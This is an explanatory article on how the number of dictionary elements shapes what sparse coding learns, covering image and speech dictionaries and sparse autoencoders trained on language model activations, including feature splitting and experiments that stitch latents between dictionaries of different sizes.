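# How dictionary size changes what sparse coding learns from images and from neural network activations

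## What does a dictionary do, and what does its size control?

Sparse coding describes each data point, such as a small patch of a photograph or a list of numbers read out of a neural network, as a weighted sum of patterns from a fixed set. Only a handful of the patterns get a nonzero weight for any one data point. The set is called the dictionary, and each pattern in it is a dictionary element. A learning algorithm finds the elements from the data, but the person running it chooses beforehand how many there will be.

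The method goes back to Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They wanted to explain why many cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge only at one place, angle and scale. They trained a dictionary on patches of nature photographs to preserve the image while using few elements at a time. The elements it learned were small oriented edges at different scales, much like the patterns that the cells prefer. In the 2020s, researchers who study language models took up the idea to find out which concepts a network represents internally. In their survey of that field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace one of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), directly to the older work on sparse coding.

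### The objective

Write a data vector as $x$, with $n$ entries, and the $M$ dictionary elements as $d_1, \dots, d_M$, each of them also a vector with $n$ entries. The model is

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i d_i + r$$

The number $a_i$ is the coefficient of element $i$, meaning how much of that element goes into this particular data point, and $r$ is the residual, whatever the sum leaves out. The elements stay the same for all data points while the coefficients change from one to the next. Training looks for elements and coefficients that make the following quantity small on average over the data:

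$$E = \Big\| x - \sum_{i} a_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} S(a_i)$$

The first term is the squared length of the residual, so it is large when the sum is a poor copy of $x$. The second term is the sparsity penalty, where the function $S$ assigns a penalty to each coefficient. The user sets $\lambda$, a positive number that controls how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of $S$, including $|a|$ and $\log(1+a^2)$, and got similar dictionary elements with each.

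*Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, 2009) interprets the same objective in terms of probability. If the residual is Gaussian noise and each coefficient is drawn independently from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, then the coefficients that minimise $E$ are the most probable ones given the image. Natural images violate the independence assumption because the coefficients of neighbouring elements have to change together to follow an edge as it moves across a patch.

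Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of nonzero coefficients for a given input, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. People usually care about L0, since a person can read a short list of active elements. But L0 changes only in whole-number steps, which gives a training algorithm no slope to follow. L1 has a slope and serves as a substitute. For a single element of length 1 whose dot product with $x$ is a positive number $p$, with $S(a) = |a|$, $E$ is smallest at $a = p - \lambda/2$ when $p$ exceeds $\lambda/2$, and at $a = 0$ otherwise. The penalty removes weak coefficients, as intended, but it also shrinks the strong ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, note that this shrinkage harms reconstruction. Doubling an element's length and halving its coefficient also halves its L1 penalty without changing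 the reconstruction, so implementations commonly hold every element at length 1.

A larger dictionary can lower the objective $E$ by reconstructing the input more accurately or by making its code sparser, and we can't tell which from $E$ alone. For example, a dictionary with elements $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ rebuilds $x = (1, 1)$ exactly by using both elements with coefficient 1, so L0 is 2 and L1 is 2. If we add a third element, $(0.71, 0.71)$, which points in the same direction as $x$, it rebuilds $x$ equally well on its own with coefficient 1.41, so L0 is 1 and L1 is 1.41. Here $E$ falls only because the code is sparser.

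### Overcompleteness

A dictionary with as many independent elements as the data have dimensions can represent each $x$ without a residual in exactly one way. Adding more elements allows infinitely many such representations, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is chosen. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) call a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. The degree of overcompleteness is the ratio of elements to effective dimensions.

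The difference between effective and raw dimension matters most for images. Olshausen and colleagues cut photographs into patches of 16×16 pixels, or 256 numbers per patch. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and most of the variance in a photograph comes from coarse, slow changes in brightness, so an objective built on squared error would mostly reward getting the coarse structure right. To prevent this, they whitened the images, which means rescaling them so that coarse and fine structure have similar variance, and filtered out the finest detail. This left about 100 independent dimensions per patch. A dictionary of 100 basis functions (the name for dictionary elements in image models) is then 1× overcomplete, and one of 1,024 is about 10×. Dividing 1,024 by the pixel count would give only 4×. The original 1996 dictionary had 192 basis functions for patches of the same size, so it was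 roughly 2× overcomplete by this measure, despite having fewer basis functions than pixels.

An SAE's data are activations. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, which is the data point $x$. Leask and colleagues collected 768-entry vectors from layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as it processed 300 million tokens of web text. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents (the elements of an SAE), or 1× to 128×. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used 512 to 131,072 latents on a small model whose activations have 512 entries, or 1× to 256×. These ratios count every entry in the vector. If the activations fill fewer dimensions, as pixel patches do, the true overcompleteness is higher, so "10×" for images and "10×"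 for a language model are only roughly equivalent.

Dictionary size and sparsity are separate settings. All eight SAEs in the GPT-2 series had the same penalty weight. The largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest, but it averaged only 43.9 active latents per token, compared with 35.2 for the smallest. Reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 over the same range. Dictionary size therefore mostly set how many directions were available, and the number active at once changed little. Some authors report sparsity as a percentage of the dictionary, which can mislead because 1% of 1,000 elements and 10% of 100 elements are both ten active elements.

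### Finding the coefficients

For images, the usual procedure solves a small optimisation problem for every patch. It holds the dictionary fixed and adjusts the coefficients step by step until $E$ stops falling. In the scheme of Olshausen and Field, the change in each coefficient depends on the overlap between its element and the image, minus whatever the active elements already account for, minus a penalty term that pulls the coefficient towards zero. Elements therefore compete. If two of them resemble the same edge, both coefficients begin to grow, but the other shrinks as the better match accounts for more of the edge. An element can overlap strongly with an image and still end with a coefficient of zero. Once the coefficients have settled, the algorithm moves the elements slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then takes the next images. The 1996 dictionary took about 400,000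 patch presentations. Coefficients in these models may usually be negative, because the penalty depends only on their size. A negative coefficient turns a light bar on a dark ground into a dark bar on a light one.

An SAE replaces that per-input optimisation with a single calculation. It has two parts:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

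The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a vector of offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$. The ReLU function then sets every negative result to zero. The output $f(x)$ is a list of $M$ latent activations, which correspond to the coefficients $a_i$. The decoder uses these activations to form a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then adds its own offsets to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns are called decoder directions and are the dictionary elements $d_i$. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce the same sum of squared error and sparsity penalty. Some newer designs drop the L1 penalty. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses L0 directly.

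The encoder makes an SAE differ from image sparse coding in two ways. First, latent activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents where a signed dictionary could use one element in both directions. Second, each latent computes its activation from $x$ alone, without the step in which active elements reduce the input to competing elements. Any such competition between latents has to be learned in the encoder weights.

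Bricken and colleagues chose the simpler method for two reasons. It scales to very large datasets (they trained on 8 billion activation vectors), and they thought its limited power was an advantage. An iterative solver might find features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE encoder closely resembles the model's own layers. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, consider this restriction excessive, because a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) builds its activations through many rounds of computation. They also prove that such a one-pass encoder must sometimes miss the best sparse code even where theory guarantees that an optimiser could find it, a shortfall they call the amortisation gap. It arises because the encoder's output before the ReLU is a linear function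 of $x$, so it can vary in only as many dimensions as $x$ has, which is too few to get every possible sparse code right.

The proof covers all sparse signals, and it does not establish how large the gap is on real activations. On synthetic data with 16 known features squeezed into 8 dimensions, iterative sparse coding recovered the true coefficients better than an SAE did, by more than 10% on a correlation measure. On GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 16,896 elements, the results were mixed. The iterative method used about 19 active elements per token against 36 for the SAE, but reconstructed slightly worse (a normalised error of 0.070 against 0.061). Automated descriptions of the elements predicted their activity about equally well for both methods, so the iterative method's elements would have been little easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues say that they had not tuned the iterative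 method for that scale. The gap is real, but it may not explain every difference between SAEs and image dictionaries.

### More features than neurons

The main reason to expect a 768-dimensional activation to need thousands of dictionary elements is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed this to explain why single neurons in language models often respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron that reacts to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace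 of others, but when each feature is rare, few are active together and the network can filter out most of the noise. In the opening example of *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were always present, and stored more of them in overlapping directions when they were rare. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far results from such tiny networks apply to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that neurons can respond to several things without superposition if the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. Superposition makes it reasonable to try an overcomplete dictionary on activations, but it does not determine how many elements to use, and the true features of a trained network are usually unknown.

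### Why the size matters to the person using the dictionary

People train SAEs to find latents that are active when a particular concept is present, so that they can monitor a model for that concept or change the model's behaviour by turning the concept up or down. The dictionary's size, which is fixed before training, affects whether such a latent exists. In an example from Leask and colleagues, an SAE with 1,536 latents has one that responds to the phrase "make sure", while an SAE with 768 latents, trained on the same activations, has no counterpart. The smaller SAE's nearest decoder directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that latent's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The smaller SAE also reconstructs the activations worse on text where the "make sure" latent is active (an error of 3.29, against 2.70 elsewhere). The larger SAE's error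 also rises on this text, but by half as much. Someone who searched only the smaller dictionary might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the phrase.

A larger dictionary is not simply better, because size also changes what the individual elements represent. On images, extra elements cover orientation and position more finely, and past a certain size the dictionary also includes shapes that small dictionaries lack. On network activations, several narrow latents replace a broad one (feature splitting), and a general latent may fail to activate on the inputs where a more specific latent is active (feature absorption). A concept that has its own latent in a small dictionary may be spread over a dozen latents in a large one. It is unclear whether these changes in images and networks have one cause, the sparsity penalty acting on a growing number of elements, or several. It is also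 unclear whether any one size gives the correct list of features, or whether each size gives a list at a different level of detail.

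## How does a dictionary for images change as it grows?

The edges in a photograph vary continuously in position, angle and scale, but a dictionary has a fixed number of elements, so each element has to cover a range of similar edges. Researchers call this way of covering a continuous quantity tiling. As the dictionary grows, each element can cover a narrower range, and new kinds of element also appear.

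The main evidence comes from experiments that Olshausen and colleagues published in 2009, which used dictionaries up to 10× overcomplete. Olshausen's earlier dictionaries of oriented edges had been at most about 2× overcomplete.

### Nine dictionaries and a baseline

Olshausen and colleagues used about a million whitened 16×16 patches from 50 photographs. They first trained the 1× dictionary of 100 functions as a baseline. They set the sparsity penalty so that the reconstruction reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 11 decibels, which means the residual had about 8% of the variance of the original. The average patch used 20 of the 100 functions.

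They then trained nine dictionaries to compare with the baseline, three each at 2.5×, 5× and 10×. At each size, they adjusted the penalty so that the average patch used 10% of the dictionary in one, 5% in another and 1% in the third.

Most of the baseline functions look like Gabor functions, which are small patterns of parallel light and dark stripes that fade out at the sides. To compare shapes across dictionaries, the team measured the range of stripe widths each function responds to, in octaves (an octave is a doubling), and the range of angles it responds to, in degrees. A function with many stripes responds to a narrower range of stripe widths than one with only one or two. A long thin function responds to few angles, while a round spot responds to all of them equally.

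The baseline functions formed a single cluster around 1.5 octaves and 40 degrees, so they all had roughly the same shape. They differed in position within the patch, orientation and size.

### New kinds of element

As the dictionary grew, or as the code became sparser, this cluster broke up. The effect is clearest in the 10× dictionary at 1%, where three families of function are visible:

- Ridges are long, thin and sharply tuned to one angle, and they respond to a wide range of stripe widths.
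- Blobs are round spots of several sizes with no preferred angle.
- Gratings consist of several parallel stripes, so they are sharply tuned both to angle and to stripe width.

A few functions look like curved contours, but Olshausen and colleagues note that they could as easily be large blobs cut off by the edge of the patch.

They suggest that ridges suit edges and contours, while blobs suit corners, line ends and junctions. They infer this from the shapes and did not measure which structures in the photographs activate which family. The inference fits the way the coefficients compete, because a ridge that matches a long edge leaves nothing for an overlapping blob to represent.

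Enlarging a dictionary does not always produce new families of functions. The same team trained dictionaries of paired functions on film clips, with an added penalty on abrupt changes over time, and the functions stayed Gabor-like even at 4×.

### How well each family covers its range

Once a dictionary has several families of functions, each family could cover its range evenly or leave gaps. Olshausen and colleagues checked this by plotting the functions. They sorted the ridges into six bands by angle and ordered each band by position across the ridge's long axis, because sliding a long ridge along its own length changes little. The coverage looked fairly even, with no obvious gaps. It was finer for horizontal and vertical ridges, which they expected because the photographs were all taken upright.

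For the blobs, they plotted only the centres of the finest-scale functions, and these points covered the whole patch fairly evenly. The gratings were harder to assess because they extend over areas of different sizes. On casual inspection, the gratings seemed to cover the combinations of angle and stripe width only sparsely.

The team said they had no rigorous answer to the question of tiling. Their plots have no numerical measure of gaps, and the plot of blobs omits all the larger ones. The plots also describe coverage at only one dictionary size, so they cannot show that the spacing became finer as the dictionary grew.

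An earlier study is more useful for that, although its dictionaries were much smaller. *Learning Sparse Image Codes using a Wavelet Pyramid Architecture* (Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki, 2000) describes a model that learns a handful of small patterns and repeats each one at every second pixel and at every scale, in steps of one octave. Because the repetition covers position and scale, an additional pattern can add only a new angle or shape. With three patterns, the dictionary has as many coefficients as the image has pixels. Four patterns make it about 1.3× overcomplete, and six make it 2×.

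The learned patterns were all oriented and looked like rotated copies of one another that covered the angles evenly, unlike the standard hand-designed wavelets for image compression. With four patterns instead of three, each responded to a narrower range of angles, as expected if the patterns divide the angles more finely. With six, the range did not narrow further, so the patterns overlapped more. The patterns were only five pixels wide, which may have limited how sharply they could be tuned, but the study did not test this.

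Finer tiling might not use up all the new elements, partly because it has to cover four quantities: an edge's position in two directions, its angle and its scale. If a dictionary grew tenfold and spread the new elements evenly over all four, it would have only about 1.8 times as many steps in each, because 1.8 to the fourth power is about 10. New shapes may be a better use of some of those elements. This is a guess about the cause, which none of these studies measured.

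### Size or sparsity?

The 2009 experiments varied both dictionary size and sparsity, and the effects of the two are hard to separate because the team set sparsity as a percentage of the dictionary. The table converts the percentages into the approximate number of active functions per patch in each of the nine dictionaries; the baseline used 20.

| Dictionary | 10% active | 5% active | 1% active |
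|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 25 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 5× | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 10× | 100 | 50 | 10 |

With about the same number of active functions, a dictionary two to four times as large reconstructed the patches hardly any better. The 2.5× dictionary at 10% and the 5× dictionary at 5% both used about 25 functions per patch and reached 13 decibels. The 10× dictionary at 1% used about 10 functions and the 2.5× dictionary at 5% used about 12, and both reached a little over 8 decibels.

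The percentage matters instead because it is the share of patches on which the average function is active, so a function is active a tenth as often at 1% as at 10%. There is good evidence that making functions active less often can produce new families even when the dictionary stays the same size.

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, compared two kinds of penalty in dictionaries that were all 3× overcomplete. The soft penalty was the original one from Olshausen and Field, which grows smoothly with the coefficient and allows many small values. Their hard penalty charges a fixed price $\theta$ for every active element, whatever its coefficient. If the error is half the squared residual, an element of length 1 with coefficient $a$ can reduce it by at most $a^2/2$. Activating it therefore pays only if

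$$\frac{a^2}{2} > \theta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad |a| > \sqrt{2\theta}$$

With $\theta = 0.31$, no coefficient should fall between zero and about 0.79, and the measured coefficients had a gap of about that width.

Trained on the same kind of patches, the model with the soft penalty learned only edge detectors, while the model with the hard penalty also learned blobs and functions with many stripes. Recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of monkeys show a similar variety, which Rehn and Sommer set out to explain. They chose the value of $\theta$ for each model that best matched the monkey data, so the hard model's match is partly a result of tuning. But the soft model still produced no blobs when tuned the same way.

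They attribute the difference to the number of active elements. With the hard penalty, far fewer elements are active on each patch, so each element represents a small, tightly selected sample of patches. The learning rule changes an element in proportion to its coefficient, so patches on which the element is inactive don't change it. An element that is slightly active on many patches presumably takes the shape they have in common, which is a short edge, while an element that is active on only a few can take a more unusual shape, such as a corner.

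The choice of elements also matters. As a control, Rehn and Sommer took the code found with the soft penalty, removed its small coefficients and readjusted the rest to fit the image as well as possible. At every level of sparsity they tried, this code reconstructed the image worse than the one found with the hard penalty.

Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, reached a similar result with newer algorithms. They trained dictionaries of 500 elements on 16×16 patches under the L1 penalty and three penalties that come closer to counting active elements. They call this 2× overcomplete based on the number of pixels, but relative to effective dimensions it may be nearer 5×. At the same reconstruction error, the L1 penalty needed the most active elements and produced only oriented functions. The CEL0 penalty, which gave the sparsest code, also produced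 round ones.

They then raised the L1 penalty until the L1 code was about as sparse as the CEL0 code. Round functions appeared again in a dictionary of the same size, but the reconstruction error was about three times as large. This is fairly direct evidence that sparsity causes the round functions, and that the type of penalty matters mainly because some penalties reach that sparsity with less error.

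When elements are rarely active, a larger dictionary loses less of the image. In the 1% column of the 2009 experiments, the 2.5× dictionary reached only 3.2 decibels, which leaves almost half of the variance in the residual. The 5× dictionary reached 5.3 decibels and left about 30%, and the 10× dictionary left about 15%. A small dictionary can also have rarely active elements, but then so few are active on any one patch that most of the detail is lost.

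As a dictionary grows, each element can also become active less often, even if the sparsity penalty isn't raised. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) describes a model that learns from the data how likely each element is to be active. On whitened patches of 8×8 pixels, this probability fell in inverse proportion to the dictionary's size, so the average number of active elements per patch stayed nearly constant. When the researchers instead fixed the probability at one half, the model used only slightly more than half of the 256 elements in a 4× overcomplete dictionary, and the others had almost no length. So extra elements may be of little use unless the code is sparse.

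The 2009 experiments suggest that dictionary size has effects beyond making elements rarer. Olshausen and colleagues report that the cluster broke up when either overcompleteness or sparsity increased. Down a column of the table, the shapes became more varied even though each function was active equally often and the number of active functions per patch rose fourfold. The researchers judged this from scatter plots and did not count the functions in each family, so it is difficult to say how much size contributes by itself.

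In *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013) trained several models at a range of dictionary sizes and classified each basis function as Gabor-like or "globular" (blob-shaped). In standard sparse coding with an L1-type penalty, the share of globular functions tended to rise with dictionary size but stayed low throughout.

The same study found that the share of blobs also depends on how a model combines its elements. Standard sparse coding adds them, but in a photograph, a near branch hides the one behind it instead of adding to its brightness. Bornschein and colleagues therefore tested a model that gives each pixel the value of whichever active element is strongest there. It produced a high share of blobs at every size they tried, even when they fixed its sparsity to that of a comparable additive model. The whitening method also changed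 the share. A higher share of blobs in a larger dictionary can therefore be attributed to size only if the preprocessing, the penalty and the combination rule were the same.

### What the extra elements are worth

Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, tested whether more varied dictionaries describe images better or are just more elaborate. He held reconstruction quality fixed and compared the L1 norms of the codes. As the dictionaries approached 10×, new types of element appeared again, and the L1 norm was lower than with less varied dictionaries. The coefficients of a patch, ranked from largest to smallest, also fell towards zero faster, so a few elements accounted for more of the patch.

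A larger dictionary should reach a lower L1 norm, because training minimises that norm and the larger dictionary could always contain a copy of the smaller one. Denoising is a more independent test, since training does not optimise for it directly. The model has to recover a clean image from one with added noise, and a dictionary does well if its elements match real structure better than they match noise. Olshausen found that the more overcomplete dictionaries did better, but he describes the gains as modest.

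The gains in the wavelet study were also small. At the same number of bits per image, the dictionary with four learned patterns reached 11.9 decibels, the one with three reached 11.2, and the best hand-designed wavelet in the comparison, which the FBI uses to store fingerprints, reached 11.4. At stronger compression the learned patterns lost their advantage. Olshausen, Sallee and Lewicki attributed this to overlap between the patterns, which increases the error when the coefficients are rounded.

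The largest reported benefit of dictionary size comes from Rentzeperis and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of 500 to 5,000 elements. They found that the L1 penalty needed about 5,000 elements to reconstruct images as well as CEL0 did with 500. They describe sparsity as constant across these sizes, by which they mean that the percentage of active elements stayed between 1.05% and 1.32%. The number of active elements therefore grew from about 5–7 in the smallest dictionary to 50–66 in the largest. Because the L1 model caught up with ten times as many elements and about ten times as many active ones, the comparison doesn't show which of the two increases reduced the error. CEL0 failed to converge on some patches beyond 1,000 elements, so there is no result for it in large dictionaries.

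Variety among filters seems to help even when the dictionary stays the same size. *Kernel Heterogeneity Improves Sparseness of Natural Images Representations* (2023) compares two dictionaries with equal numbers of oriented filters. In one, every filter responds to an equally wide range of angles, while the other mixes filters with wide and narrow ranges. The mixed dictionary gave sparser codes. This tests only one kind of variety, since neither dictionary started out with blobs, but it supports the idea that a dictionary of identically shaped edges is a poor match for photographs.

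### The same growth in speech

Edges are peculiar to images, so other data may not show the same pattern. In *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012) trained dictionaries on recorded speech. They converted the recordings to spectrograms, which show how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. They then cut the spectrograms into 216-millisecond segments and reduced each segment from 6,400 numbers to 200. Their dictionaries ranged from half as many elements as dimensions (0.5×) to four times as many (4×).

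Some elements of the 0.5× dictionary were stacks of harmonics, the evenly spaced tones of a voice. Others matched the sudden start of a sound, or formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. Still others were small checkerboards, in which energy at one pitch and moment goes with a lack of it at neighbouring ones. The larger dictionaries had these types and new ones. The 4× dictionary had, among others, a stack of harmonics with a second, negative stack beside it, a larger checkerboard of about eight fields, and a checkerboard that covered many pitches and repeated for many cycles.

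Speech dictionaries also grow by addition, but this growth seems to depend less on the penalty than it does for images. On images, Rehn and Sommer got blobs from a hard penalty and only edges from a soft one. On speech, Carlson and colleagues found that variety increased with dictionary size under a hard penalty, a soft penalty, and the original algorithm of Olshausen and Field. They take this to suggest that speech really does consist of a few active components at a time, because it has been proved that for such signals an L1 penalty can find the same components as a penalty on the number of active components. But the proof shows only that the methods agree if the signal is sparse, so their agreement doesn't establish that speech is sparse.

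The researchers identified the types by looking at the elements, as Olshausen and colleagues had for images, but they also measured how many sound segments used each element. In the 0.5× dictionary this usage rose in steps, each corresponding roughly to one type, with harmonic stacks used least and small checkerboards most. In the 4× dictionary the types were still in separate parts of the usage range, but the steps were much less distinct. The larger dictionary had new types as well as more elements with shapes between those of the old types.

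## How does a dictionary for network activations change as it grows?

As dictionaries for images and speech grew, they gained finer versions of existing elements and new kinds of elements. The same happens in SAEs trained on language models. An SAE latent often represents something a person can describe, such as a topic or a phrase, so researchers can compare what the latents in small and large dictionaries represent. They can also move latents from one dictionary into another and measure what they contribute.

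### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues first reported how latents change with dictionary size. They compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for the same small model. One example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as a string of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to activate on every token of such a string. The middle dictionary had three, and the largest had many more. They called this increase in the number of latents for the same concept "feature splitting".

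The three latents in the middle dictionary each cover part of what the single latent covered. One activates mainly on tokens made of letters and another mainly on digits. Both raise the probability of much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives far less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. They could not tell what the third latent responded to until they noticed that it activated strongly on a token that decodes to six spaces. It activates on base64 strings that encode readable text, a distinction they had not set out to find.

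A second example is a latent in the smallest dictionary that is most active on the word "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of general nouns such as "denominator" and "theorem". In the largest of the three dictionaries, separate latents do this for separate subjects. The machine learning latent raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", the abstract algebra latent that of "quotient" and "subgroup", and the gravitation latent that of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The narrower latents therefore differ both in the text that activates them and in their effect on the model's predictions.

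The team compared how strongly latents were active on the same tokens to work out which ones were related. They found that latents could merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so a narrow latent could have several ancestors. With splitting alone, the links would form a tree, with each narrow latent descending from one broad one.

Splitting also explained some latents that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contained many latents that activated whenever one token occurred, such as a "P" at the start of a word. It would be odd for the model to use capacity on these, because it can learn which tokens usually follow "P" by simpler means. Larger dictionaries contained many "P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the prediction.

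Bricken and colleagues conjectured from these observations that there is an ideal set of "true features", which training would find if the dictionary had unlimited size. Many of these features would form tight clusters with similar directions, because they have similar effects on the model. For example, features for full stops in different contexts should all predict a space and a capital letter. A dictionary too small to hold every feature in a cluster would learn one less specific latent that covers roughly the whole cluster. If so, the choice of size would matter less than it seems, and a small dictionary would be a usable summary of a large one.

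In the GPT-2 dictionaries, for example, the SAE with 768 latents has a latent for weekdays, and the one with 49,152 has latents for the individual days. In a discussion of Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, one of the two reports that the weekday direction is close to the average of the directions for single days. The larger SAE also has latents that respond to several days, so the weekday latent doesn't split cleanly into seven.

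In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. The 1-million dictionary has a latent for popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. The 34-million dictionary has one for the Golden Gate Bridge itself, though it also activates weakly on other bridges and monuments. This looks like the same shift from broad to narrow latents, but these examples alone do not establish that the second latent split off from the first.

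The nominal sizes overstate how much these dictionaries grew. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents, so a 32-fold increase in dictionary size gave about an 11-fold increase in live latents.

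The same study, which Leask and colleagues cite, also found that the larger dictionaries had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. This does not fit the account of splitting, because a small dictionary that represents the same things as a large one, only more coarsely, should not miss elements altogether.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested the idea of a correct list of features more systematically. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no alternative version of it), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (none of its units can be broken into smaller ones). The "true features" of Bricken and colleagues would presumably qualify. Leask and colleagues ran their tests on the eight GPT-2 small SAEs and on two that Google DeepMind had released for its open model Gemma 2 2B.

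The GPT-2 series gives the background for the comparison:

| Latents | Active latents per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Each doubling of the dictionary size lowers the error, but the first lowers it by 18% and the last by only 6%. The improvement could come from finer versions of latents that the small SAE already had, or from latents for things it had missed. The error alone does not show which.

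The method for separating them, SAE stitching, relies on the fact that a reconstruction is a sum, so researchers can take a latent from a large SAE and add its contribution to the reconstruction of a small one. Suppose the small SAE leaves a residual $r$ on some token, and the added latent has activation $a$ and a decoder direction $d$ of length 1. The squared error then changes by

$$\|r - a\,d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = a^2 - 2a\,(r \cdot d)$$

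This is negative only if $r \cdot d$ is greater than $a/2$, which means the small SAE must have missed more than half of what the latent adds. If it had missed nothing along $d$, the reconstruction would now contain the same component twice, and the error would rise by $a^2$. (Stitching also averages the two decoders' offsets, but these were nearly identical.)

Testing every combination of latents this way would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by direction. They compared each latent in the larger SAE with the one in the smaller SAE that had the most similar decoder direction, and called it novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel with respect to the smallest, including the "make sure" latent. Its three nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE concern related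 ideas ("suggest" and "report", "surely" and "no doubt", and protection and security), but none of them means "make sure". By contrast, each SAE has a latent for the word "with", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

Bussmann and Leask report that adding each latent by itself lowered the error for 628 of the 657 novel latents, as it should if they carry something new. Adding a reconstruction latent raised the error in 598 of 879 cases and lowered it in the other 281. The threshold predicts the direction of the change for about 80% of latents, and nearly all its mistakes are reconstruction latents that look redundant but still lower the error.

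Adding all 657 novel latents at once reduced the small SAE's error by almost 10%. The full 1,536-latent SAE has 18% lower error than the small SAE, so the novel latents account for a little over half of the improvement. This is good evidence that the small SAE is incomplete, meaning that its error comes partly from missing concepts that finer versions of its existing latents would not have supplied.

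The reconstruction latents can't simply be added, so the team swapped them in. They linked each latent in the small SAE to every latent in the large SAE whose similarity to it exceeded the threshold, then replaced the small SAE's latents in each connected group with the large SAE's. The swaps usually reduced the number of active latents. Most raised the error slightly, but together they lowered it, so a few must have lowered it a great deal. By adding the novel latents and then making the swaps, the team could move gradually from 768 latents to 1,536 and eventually to 12,288.

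Bussmann and Leask also tried keeping only the additions. They started from the smallest SAE, added every latent from the next size that didn't resemble any already there, repeated this for larger sizes, and then retrained the decoder. A combined dictionary of about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But they made no swaps, so many more latents were active at once. With about 10,500 latents, the combined dictionary had 110 active per token, against 44 for an ordinary SAE of 12,288. The results suggest that many of the latents in a large SAE are there mainly to keep the code sparse. They don't show that the combined dictionary is better, since a weaker sparsity penalty would also have lowered the error.

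### What the similarity threshold assumes

The 0.7 threshold has no theoretical basis. Bussmann and Leask call it somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it because it was about where most latents switched from lowering the error to raising it. The Gemma SAEs, which had 16,384 and 32,768 latents, also contained novel and reconstruction latents, but the switch came at about 0.4, so applying the GPT-2 threshold would have labelled many redundant latents as novel. Shi and colleagues point out that the similarities form a continuous distribution, so a count such as 657 depends on where the cut-off is placed.

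The method also assumes that latents with similar directions activate similarly. This is mostly right for close matches. Above a similarity of 0.5, the similarity of two directions predicts how similarly the latents activate, with an $R^2$ of 0.87. But two latents can point the same way and activate on different tokens, in which case the larger SAE's latent adds new information. That may account for some of the 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the error. Others could have lowered it because the L1 penalty shrinks activations, and a second latent in the same direction partly compensates.

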